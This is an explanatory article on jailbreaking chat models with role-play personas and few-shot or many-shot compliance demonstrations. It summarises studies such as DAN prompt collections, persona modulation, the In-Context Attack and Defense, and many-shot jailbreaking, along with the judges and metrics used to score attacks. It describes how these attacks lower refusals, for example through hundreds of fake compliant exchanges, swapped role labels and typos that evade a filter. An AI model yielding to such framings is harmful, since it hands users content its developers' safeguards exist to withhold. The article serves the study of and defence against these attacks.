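# Role-play and few-shot demonstrations as a jailbreak of chat models, and why no encryption is needed

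## What are refusals, personas and demonstrations in a chat model?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most questions, but their developers train them to decline requests that the developers judge harmful. This trained behaviour is called refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Some jailbreaks rewrite the request in a cipher or a character code. Others leave every word readable and give the model a character to play, worked examples of questions and answers, or both. The best-known readable case is SelfCipher, from *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), in which the user tells the model that a cipher is in use, although all the text is in ordinary language.

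Why such a prompt could work at all depends on what a chat model does with the text it receives.

### Prediction, and the learned tendency to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, written P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) formally defines a response as a string of such draws conditioned on the prompt. The draws are usually random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random they are, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

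The first and longest stage of training, pre-training, fits these probabilities to an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" The model may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web.

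Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on many instructions paired with good answers, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. Preference fine-tuning then compares whole answers and shifts the model toward the ones that people (or another model) preferred. Developers train the model to refuse in the same way, by including harmful requests in the training material and rewarding answers that decline them.

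So a refusal is text, and it comes out of the same computation as a recipe or a poem. A company can also run a separate filter over what goes into a model and what comes out, but that is another program. Inside the model, training has made "I can't help with that" a very probable way to begin after a harmful request, and other beginnings improbable. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put this as a simple mixture:

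P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

Here P_H is a distribution of harmful answers, P_S is a distribution of safe ones, and λ is the weight on the harmful part. Safety training lowers λ, but Wei and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect λ to reach exactly zero, because language is so varied and the training data contains so much toxic text.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 research post on the forum LessWrong, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, against 90% for the chat versions of the same models, so post-training strengthened a tendency that was already partly there. Some of the base models' refusals may come from ChatGPT transcripts in the training data, though the oldest of the three, which predates ChatGPT, still refused about half the requests. A smaller check in the discussion under the post is perhaps more telling. Another base model, Pythia 12B,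 refused 13% of harmful requests, but it refused all of them when given a short preamble about a helpful and polite assistant. It often refused by saying that it did not understand.

In the other experiment, reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, and sampled 100 answers to each. An automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training makes harmful answers less likely but does not rule them out. They call this a hypothesis because incoherent answers can fool a judge. The result also may not hold for newer or larger models.

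### How a conversation becomes one sequence

A piece of formatting code called the chat template turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens before the model receives it. Each message gets a role, which is "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person typing, or "assistant" for the model's replies. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends and which role it has. In Lambert's example, the system prompt asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The sequence ends with the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there.

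The role markers are a convention. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that different model families mark the same role with entirely different tokens, and according to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Google's Gemma-2-9B template has no system role.

In a longer conversation, the earlier questions and answers come before the new question in the same row of tokens. With many programming interfaces, the caller sends them again with each request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that by default they must send the full history every time, and that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. Its documentation calls invented ones "synthetic assistant messages". Developers have ordinary uses for these, such as showing the model the format they want. But a caller can also insert a question nobody asked and an answer the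 model never gave, wrapped in the same markers as a real exchange, and the tokens don't record who wrote them. Someone limited to a chat window can still type the invented exchange as plain text inside one message. It won't have the right markers, but the model can still continue the pattern.

### A role and three rhymes

Suppose a developer wants replies in rhyme. The system prompt casts the model as a village poet who answers practical questions in verse. Three invented exchanges follow. In the first, a user asks when the library opens, and the model answers, "At nine the doors swing open wide; bring back your books and step inside." In the second, the user asks about boiling an egg, and the model answers, "Eight minutes in a rolling pot, then peel it while the shell is hot." In the third, the user asks about the colour of the sky, and the model answers, "The air flings blue light far and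 wide, so blue arrives from every side." The real question, how to keep bread fresh, comes after these exchanges.

The most likely continuation is now a rhyming couplet about bread. The role makes verse likely, but a village poet could equally write a limerick or a forty-line ode. The examples narrow the form to two rhyming lines that contain a usable answer. The model follows the examples' way of answering even though none of them is about bread.

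A persona prompt, also called a role-play prompt, assigns the model a character, profession or role. A demonstration, or shot, is a worked example in the prompt. A few-shot prompt has a handful of demonstrations, and a many-shot prompt has dozens or hundreds. Picking up a pattern from demonstrations is called in-context learning. As Wei and colleagues describe it, the prompt lists pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_k, y_k) and then a new input x, and the model answers x as if it had learned the rule that links each x to its y. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, so the effect ends when the prompt is removed.

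In a few-shot jailbreak, the demonstrations show a pattern of compliance: harmful questions followed by answers instead of refusals. They need not share a topic with the real request.

Personas plausibly influence the model for a related reason. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, a persona prompt elicits a different character. One commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* similarly suggested that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples in a "henchman" than in an "assistant".

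An encoding attack changes the request itself by putting it into a cipher, a character code or some other form that isn't plain language. For example, a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet turns "hello" into "khoor". The attacker hopes that the model can still read the request but that its safety training, which developers conduct mostly in natural language, doesn't cover encoded text.

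### Hidden states and directions

The model turns input tokens into output probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector for each token, often with thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. In a simplified example with only two numbers, each hidden state is a point on a map. Harmless requests cluster around (1, 2) and harmful ones around (4, 2). The arrow from the first average to the second, three steps east, is a direction, a line along which some property varies. Steering means changing hidden states while the model runs. Adding the arrow to a harmless request at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 2), among the harmful ones. Removing the direction sets every point's east-west coordinate to zero, which moves both clusters to (0, 2), so later layers can no longer use that coordinate to separate them. In general, removing a direction replaces the hidden state h with h −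 (h·r)r, where r is the direction scaled to length one.

*Base LLMs refuse too* applied this method to 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Adding the resulting "refusal direction" made base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in two of the three models but did not work in the oldest. Where one reads the hidden state also matters. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an especially clear safety signal at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn.

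### How researchers count a success

Yuan and colleagues report an unsafety rate, the share of all responses that a judge labels unsafe. The judge was GPT-4, with a separate prompt for each category of harm, and its accuracy averaged 96.3% in a human check of the crimes category. They also report a validity rate, the share of responses that human readers found natural and relevant to the question. Readers need both rates because the unsafety rate includes invalid responses in its denominator. If a cipher produces 50 gibberish answers and 50 readable ones, and 40 of the readable ones are unsafe, the unsafety rate is 40%, although 80% of the readable answers are unsafe.

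Most other work reports an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The rate depends heavily on the judge, the requests and the number of attempts.

The simplest judge is a keyword match, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. It therefore miscounts answers that withhold the information without using such a phrase. For harmless questions that look harmful, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count a response as a refusal if it seems helpful but leaves out the core information. Other judges grade quality. Nguyen and colleagues had a Qwen3 model apply the published StrongREJECT scheme, which gives an answer a score of (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8, where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the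 answer is, each from 1 to 5. They counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

They then used three judges to score the same attacks on 50 requests and three small open models. The figures below are averages over the models.

| Attack | Keyword match | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request translated into a rare language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
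| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation is the best attack under one judge and the worst under another. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's final answers and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The classifier's score of zero for DeepInception also shows that no judge is always the strictest.

Judges can also err differently on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which two models each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 46%, so the 14-point gap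 comes entirely from the judge's errors.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 1%, that chance is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, in which a method with 392 tries per request scored 89% and a rival with one try scored 31%. In their own test, they sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a very high temperature and got a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% that an earlier survey with a similar judge reported for its best jailbreak. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, ran their models at temperature zero.

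The requests also vary. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) used 330 requests across 11 kinds of harm, while Yuan and colleagues used 199 in each of 11 domains. Some sets contain items that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on adult dating apps in a set of 160 supposedly forbidden questions, and they judged only one of the set's ten political items a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

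We therefore can't infer much about which attack is stronger from a 70% success rate in one paper and a 40% success rate in another. Comparisons within a single study that uses the same requests, judge and number of attempts are much safer, provided the judge is about as reliable on one attack's answers as on another's.

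## How far does a persona alone weaken refusals?

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing prompts meant to get around its refusals. The best-known prompt cast the model as DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character supposedly free of the rules that apply to ordinary chatbots. In it, the user repeats this claim in several ways, tells the model to stay in character, and then makes the actual request in plain English.

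### The prompts that users shared

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted these jailbreaks shared only one, which suggests they were amateurs. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023.

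The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, but longer ones did not succeed significantly more often. Most were close in meaning to harmless prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, so a filter that sorts prompts by meaning would struggle to tell the two apart.

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy restricted, from fraud to legal advice. They combined each question with 55 prompts from the 11 largest families of jailbreaks, submitted each combination five times, and tested six models. They counted a response as a success only if it answered the question instead of just describing the topic.

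GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak, 68.5% on average with one, and 99.8% with the best one. The starting figure is high because the model rarely refused questions on some topics. Without a jailbreak, it answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying but only 0.7% of those about fraud. Jailbreaks raised the rate for fraud to 63.2%. On average, they raised GPT-4's overall rate from 44.2% to 68.5%, but that of Google's PaLM 2 only from 52.8% to 55.5%.

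The jailbreaks lowered GPT-3.5's rate on lobbying to 89.6%. A role can also cause refusals. In one case, the model declined to write campaign emails because that was not its assigned character's purpose.

These figures were soon out of date. When Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on later versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate fell from 67.1% on the June 2023 version to 10.3% on the November version. The rate for plain questions hardly changed. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with one of the failed prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. The safeguard was fragile. The highest success rate for any prompt was 47.7% as written, and it rose to 85.7% with typos in 10% of the words.

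### A role, a scene and a form of answer

Few of these prompts contain only a persona. A persona is the speaker, a fictional scenario is the speaker's situation, and an instruction on form sets how the answer should look. In the earlier example about keeping bread fresh, the village poet is a persona and the two rhyming lines are a form. A scenario could be that a flood has cut off the village and the baker is asking for help. A prompt can use any of the three without the others.

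The families of jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues found rely on different elements. The original DAN family relies mostly on the persona. Another family uses a scenario, describing an imaginary machine and placing the request inside it. Others require an answer in narrative style, or profanity in every sentence. The demand for profanity clearly affected the output, since an automated scorer rated over 22% of that family's answers toxic, against 0.01% for the original DAN family. But Shen and colleagues tested the prompts as users had written them and did not remove one element at a time, so we can't tell from their success rates how much the persona contributed.

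The distinction matters because an instruction about form can interfere with a refusal more directly than a persona can. If the prompt demands a cheerful opening or an encyclopedia article, the usual openings of a refusal no longer fit, whatever the persona. Marks and colleagues point out that once a model begins to comply, it tends to continue. A scenario instead changes what the request appears to be about, as in the nested science-fiction attack in the judge comparison above.

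Some recent work uses "persona" differently, to mean the identity of the attacker. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) had one model write attacks on another, GPT-OSS 120B, while posing as people such as a doctor or a curious student. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, their full method raised the success rate over 50 harmful goals from 57.7% to 97.3%. Most of that gain came from written descriptions of attack strategies, which added 34.7 points on their own. The personas mainly increased the number of different prompts that worked. Because the attacker had the personas, these results show little about what happens when the target model receives a role.

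### Personas written by another model

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of personas tailored to each topic. They used one question for each of 43 categories of harm. GPT-4, acting as a research assistant, proposed five characters who would willingly answer each question, then wrote three prompts for each character. For a question about spreading one's views, one character was an aggressive propagandist. The researchers collected three answers to each prompt, for a total of 45 per category and 1,935 per target model.

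Shah and colleagues sent the same prompts to three models. GPT-4 also served as the judge.

| Target model | Harmful answers without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

GPT-4 wrote all the personas, but Claude 2 was more vulnerable to them than GPT-4 was. When 300 answers were checked against human labels, the judge had missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates of harmful answers were probably higher.

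It's less clear that the personas were overcoming refusals. Shah and colleagues say a model would decline their questions by default, but their published examples are mild. One asks how someone might spread their perspective widely, and another asks about the roles of men and women in society. A model can answer either question harmlessly, so the low rates in the first column may include harmless answers as well as refusals. With the persona in place, GPT-4 answered the second question with a defence of male dominance, but that harm came from the persona rather than the question.

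The results by category fit this reading. The personas were most effective at eliciting xenophobia (96.3% across the three models), disinformation (83.0%) and sexism (80.7%), where an answer is harmful mostly because of the opinions the character expresses. Shah and colleagues also obtained instructions on plainly dangerous subjects, but in those cases a person edited the prompts and continued the conversation. They report these results as individual examples, without a success rate.

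### The assistant as one character among many

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chat model to a performer in improvised theatre, rather than an actor who has studied one scripted part in advance. At each point in the conversation, the model keeps a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. Adding text, such as a description of a speaker, makes some characters likelier and others less likely, which could change whether the model refuses.

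A small equation makes the idea concrete. Let w_c be the weight on character c given the prompt, and r_c the chance that this character would refuse the request. Then

P(refusal) = Σ w_c · r_c

In this invented example, a model's behavior is a weighted mix of two characters. The usual assistant refuses a certain request 98% of the time, and a reckless adviser refuses it 20% of the time. With weights of 0.95 on the assistant and 0.05 on the adviser, the model refuses 94% of the time. If a persona prompt shifts the weights to 0.30 and 0.70, the model's refusal rate falls to 43%, although the request and both characters are unchanged.

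Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the language model that produces it, much as a character in a novel is distinct from its author. On this account, refusal belongs to the Assistant, and other characters may lack it. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training contained no examples of German replies, yet the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. So a model can associate a behaviour with a named character, and a prompt that names the character can elicit that behaviour.

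The account explains several of the results so far. A persona changes which speaker the model is predicting, so it can have an effect even though it contains no information about the request. It can alter answers to harmless questions, as with the propagandist, and produce new refusals, as with the character who had no interest in campaign emails.

This account doesn't predict how large any of these effects will be. After the fact, one can always choose weights that reproduce an observed refusal rate. A model that keeps refusing under a persona also fits the account, because the Assistant may be playing the part while keeping its own standards, or the persona may have gained little weight. The account can make predictions only if someone measures the weights independently of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite some internal evidence of this sort, including an "Assistant Axis" in the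 hidden states.

Marks and colleagues also discuss a case that fits their account poorly. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and it's hard to see why such a string would suggest a more compliant character. Marks and colleagues think these strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant. If they are right, a lost refusal isn't always a change of character. They say they are unsure how complete their account is.

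### Fewer refusals without more harmful answers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, measured refusals and harmful answers separately. They took 35 characters from novels and films and had GPT-4o remove names and background, leaving only descriptions of personality. Without further changes, these descriptions had very uneven effects. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the most effective one lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 98.7% for the plain requests to 47.5%. GPT-4o refused at least 93.7% of the requests with every description.

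Zhang and colleagues then improved the descriptions with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. In each of 40 rounds, a language model blended five pairs of descriptions and rewrote, lengthened or shortened five others. The program kept the 35 that produced the fewest refusals on a separate set of 200 prompts. They put the winning description, which contained nothing about any particular request, in the system prompt.

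A classifier counted refusals, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful and scored its harm from 1 (none) to 5. The table gives the results on AdvBench, including those for a second attack that rewords the request persuasively.

| Model and prompt | Refusals | Harmful answers | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain request | 98.7% | 4.8% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.22 |
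| GPT-4o-mini, persuasive rewording | 59.8% | 48.1% | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, both | 0.8% | 68.1% | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 99.2% | 3.7% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o, persona | 0.8% | 4.4% | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o, persuasive rewording | 57.7% | 54.6% | 3.30 |
| GPT-4o, both | 0.8% | 71.2% | 3.14 |

The persona removed nearly every explicit refusal but produced almost no additional harmful answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models avoided the harmful content without openly refusing. A keyword match for refusals would have recorded a success rate of about 99%.

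How far the persona weakened refusals depends on what counts as a refusal. The persona stopped the model from opening with an apology, but made it barely more likely to provide the harmful information.

The persona had a larger effect when combined with other attacks. Adding it to persuasive rewording raised the share of answers judged harmful by 20 points on GPT-4o-mini and by almost 17 on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona lowers the model's defences, which makes the other attack more likely to work. Although more answers were judged harmful, the mean harm score stayed flat on GPT-4o-mini and fell slightly on GPT-4o. Not every combination helped. On a second set of 1,200 prompts, adding the persona to GPTFuzzer, a tool that recombines known jailbreaks, lowered its success rate on GPT-4o from 43.1% to 40.7%.

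The scoring may also be unreliable. When GPTFuzzer attacked GPT-4o-mini on that second set without a persona, the classifier labelled 92.8% of the answers refusals and the judge labelled 47.9% harmful, so at least 40% must have received both labels. Zhang and colleagues observed that some answers began with a refusal and then supplied the information, but an overlap this large may also reflect mistakes by the classifier or the judge.

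The persona that best suppresses refusals isn't the one that best draws out harmful answers. When the search selected personas for few refusals, the best one raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers on the second set from 22.5% to only 28.8%. When it selected for harmful answers instead, the rate rose to 45.1%, although the model still refused 23.7% of the time. These figures don't isolate the persona's effect, because the prompts in the second set are already jailbreaks. The persona selected for harmful answers didn't improve persuasive rewording, which scored 43.7% with it and 44.1% without it.

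Personas also transferred much better to some models than to others. The one Zhang and colleagues evolved on GPT-4o-mini cut the AdvBench refusal rate to 1.5% on GPT-4o and 24.6% on the open model Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 99.6% to 87.5% on Llama 3.1 8B.

In one of their checks, GPT-4o paraphrased the winning descriptions, which should leave the character much the same. Refusals on AdvBench rose from 1.3% to 30.2% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0.8% to 26.7% on GPT-4o. Most of the effect remained, as one would expect from the character account. But a good part of it depended on the exact wording, perhaps because 40 rounds of selection had also favoured phrases that suppress refusals for reasons unrelated to character.

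A persona works less well when nobody has tuned it to the target model, at least on small open models. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested five fixed prompts while studying how further training on harmless material affects safety. One was a version of DAN, one assigned the role of an unrestricted assistant in a single sentence, two dictated the opening or format of the answer, and one asked for a translation into Zulu. On Llama 3.1 8B, the mean success rate over all five was between 6.8% and 12.4%, depending on the training method and material.

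One attack can be stronger than an average like that suggests. DAN succeeded more often as ordinary fine-tuning went on, so the same persona prompt can become more effective after training unrelated to personas or harm. The version of DAN tested also combines the persona with a formatting instruction, to give a normal answer and an unrestricted one side by side. Of the prompts tested, the one-sentence role is the closest to a persona alone.

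## How far do demonstrations alone weaken refusals?

A few-shot jailbreak doesn't need a role-play character. Wei and colleagues tested one that uses only demonstrations of compliance, which they named the In-Context Attack. They also tested the In-Context Defense, which uses demonstrations of refusal instead.

### From one demonstration to twenty

Wei and colleagues picked 20 requests at random from AdvBench. To get harmful answers, they attacked the small open model Vicuna-7B with GCG, which searches for a near-gibberish suffix that makes a model comply. They could then put the same question-and-answer pairs in front of any request to any model. A keyword match and a trained classifier scored the responses, and a person settled disagreements. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, averaged over three repetitions.

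| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

A dash means that the prompt did not fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

One demonstration had almost no effect except on Vicuna. Five had a clear effect on the three small open models, but the attack still failed 99% of the time on GPT-4. Its success rate on GPT-4 then rose to 46% with ten demonstrations and 81% with twenty.

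These results could partly reflect similarity between the demonstrations and the test requests, because both came from AdvBench. On HarmBench, a separate benchmark and therefore a better check, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11% of the requests with no demonstrations, 12% with five and 65% with twenty. The strongest competing attack in the comparison, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, reached 43%, but Wei and colleagues took that figure from HarmBench's published results rather than running the attack themselves.

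### Demonstrations of refusal

For the defence, a developer inserts one or two harmful questions before the user's message, each followed by a refusal. On Vicuna, two such refusals lowered the success rate of suffixes that GCG had found on other models from 60% to 4%. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the request, they lowered the rate only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna, but from 20% to 2% on GPT-4. When GCG searched for a new suffix with the refusals already in place, its average success rate on the three open models was 40%, compared with 65% without them.

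The models' scores on two collections of ordinary tasks hardly changed, but those tasks don't test whether the added refusals made the models more likely to decline harmless requests that look harmful.

Wei and colleagues also put both kinds of demonstration in the same prompt, with the developer's refusals first and the attacker's compliant answers after them. On Vicuna, two refusals lowered the attack's success rate from 8% to 1% against one harmful demonstration, from 45% to 36% against five, and from 87% to 56% against ten. The refusals still had an effect when outnumbered five to one, but the attack succeeded more than half the time. The order may also have mattered, since the harmful demonstrations were closer to the real question. Wei and colleagues mention placing the refusals after the existing conversation as an alternative.

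The imbalance becomes much worse in longer prompts. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the main study of attacks with hundreds of demonstrations, tested 205 harmful demonstrations on Claude 2.0. Adding 20 demonstrations of refusal lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

Longer context windows made this attack possible. During 2023, the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels.

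Anil and colleagues generated their demonstrations with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled hundreds of question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and the target model, added the real question at the end, and sent the whole conversation to the target as a single query.

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. For one group of tests, Anil and colleagues generated about 10,000 harmful questions in four categories and sampled 512 per category. A classifier separated refusals from potentially harmful answers, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer.

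| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack's success rates were still rising at 205 demonstrations, in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, though anyone who had stopped testing at eight would have concluded that it doesn't work.

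A separate part of the team repeated the attack with different code on 200 HarmBench requests. With 128 demonstrations, it succeeded on 31% of the requests, according to a GPT-4 judge that checked whether the answer carried out the request or clearly tried to. PAIR, the best of the other attacks that the benchmark had tested on Claude 2.0 without access to its weights, succeeded on 2%.

The demonstrations don't have to cover the subject of the real question, but they must be varied. When the question was about deception and all the demonstrations were about discrimination, the attack failed. When the demonstrations came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as when they were all about deception. In most other categories, leaving out the question's own subject weakened the attack, although the success rate still rose with the number of demonstrations.

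The attack also does not depend on the official role markers. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". When the demonstrations showed insulting replies, these changes seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because the unfamiliar format was further from the conversations used in safety training. In another test they replaced the two labels with the words "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the hidden states at those words came to resemble those at the real user and assistant labels, so the model had learned from the prompt which word marked the assistant's turns.

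### The power law

Success rates are a poor measure when an attack almost never works, since the underlying probability could change greatly and 500 tries might still produce no successes. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. They report it as a negative log-likelihood, −log P, which is 0 when the model is certain to give that answer and rises as the answer becomes less likely.

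On average, the negative log-likelihood followed a simple formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and E is the average over many requests and many samples of demonstrations. C sets the height of the curve, so a larger C means the harmful answer starts out less likely. The exponent α sets how quickly more demonstrations lower the curve, and K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. When K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α.

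For example, with the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the negative log-likelihood is 8/√n. The last column shows the corresponding probability.

| Demonstrations | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

Each fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the negative log-likelihood, but the first increase raises the probability by less than two percentage points and the third raises it by 23. If K were 1 instead of 0, every probability would be lower, and none could exceed 36.8%.

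The last column makes most sense for short answers such as yes or no. A particular paragraph can have a negative log-likelihood in the hundreds even when the model is very likely to comply, because it could comply in many different words. For long answers, the curve shows how the likelihood of a given answer changes, but measuring how often the attack succeeds still requires sampling answers.

Anil and colleagues found this pattern in all their groups of tests, and also in six harmless question-answering tasks run on the base model behind Claude 2.0. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, describes the power law as a seemingly general property of in-context learning. If the same mechanism produces both the attack and ordinary in-context learning, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging the model's ability to learn from legitimate examples. However, similar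 curves are only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism.

Anil and colleagues offer a simplified model that could produce such a curve. They assume that each demonstration leaves a somewhat noisy summary of what it shows, and that a later part of the network averages these summaries before the model answers. As the number of demonstrations n grows, the noise averages out and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. They did not test whether real models work this way.

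Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. The pattern may not hold for every task, since a formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted the data well on two harmless benchmarks.

### What fine-tuning did to the curve

Under this formula, training could protect a model either by raising C, which makes a harmful answer less likely at the start, or by lowering α, which makes the model learn less from each harmful demonstration.

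Anil and colleagues measured the curve during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Both raised the intercept without lowering the exponent. They then trained the model to give harmless answers to attack prompts with up to ten demonstrations. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept rose again, but the exponent and the floor K hardly changed.

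In the invented example, where C = 8 and α = 0.5, an attacker needs 64 demonstrations to reduce the negative log-likelihood to 1. Doubling C to 16 raises that number to 256, and a long context window can hold that many. Keeping C at 8 and lowering α to 0.1 raises it to 8¹⁰, or about a billion. A higher intercept is therefore enough protection only if the context window is too short to hold the demonstrations the attacker needs.

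After enough supervised fine-tuning, harmful examples in the prompt still made harmful answers more likely, but adding harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely, because the model had already learned to give them.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later got a different result for the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, they reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on attack prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. This flattened the curve substantially and in some cases removed the slope. On one set of harmful questions with 48 demonstrations, two judges rated 54% and 56% of the original model's answers appropriate, compared with 98% after fine-tuning.

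Panickssery also worked on the earlier study, so a misunderstanding of the method probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute it to their training data, which included attacks with invented role labels as well as the standard ones. Without those examples, they say, the training did not carry over to new kinds of attack. But their model's context window held only 8,192 tokens, and they tested no more than 48 demonstrations. Their result shows that training can flatten the curve up to that number, but not that the curve stays flat at several hundred.

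### The same attack in Italian

Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024), in *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, tested the attack in Italian on six smaller open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They combined two English sets of harmful prompts, had a model without safety training answer them, and translated 418 question-and-answer pairs into Italian. GPT-4 judged the tested models' responses and agreed with a human annotator on 99% of a sample of 300.

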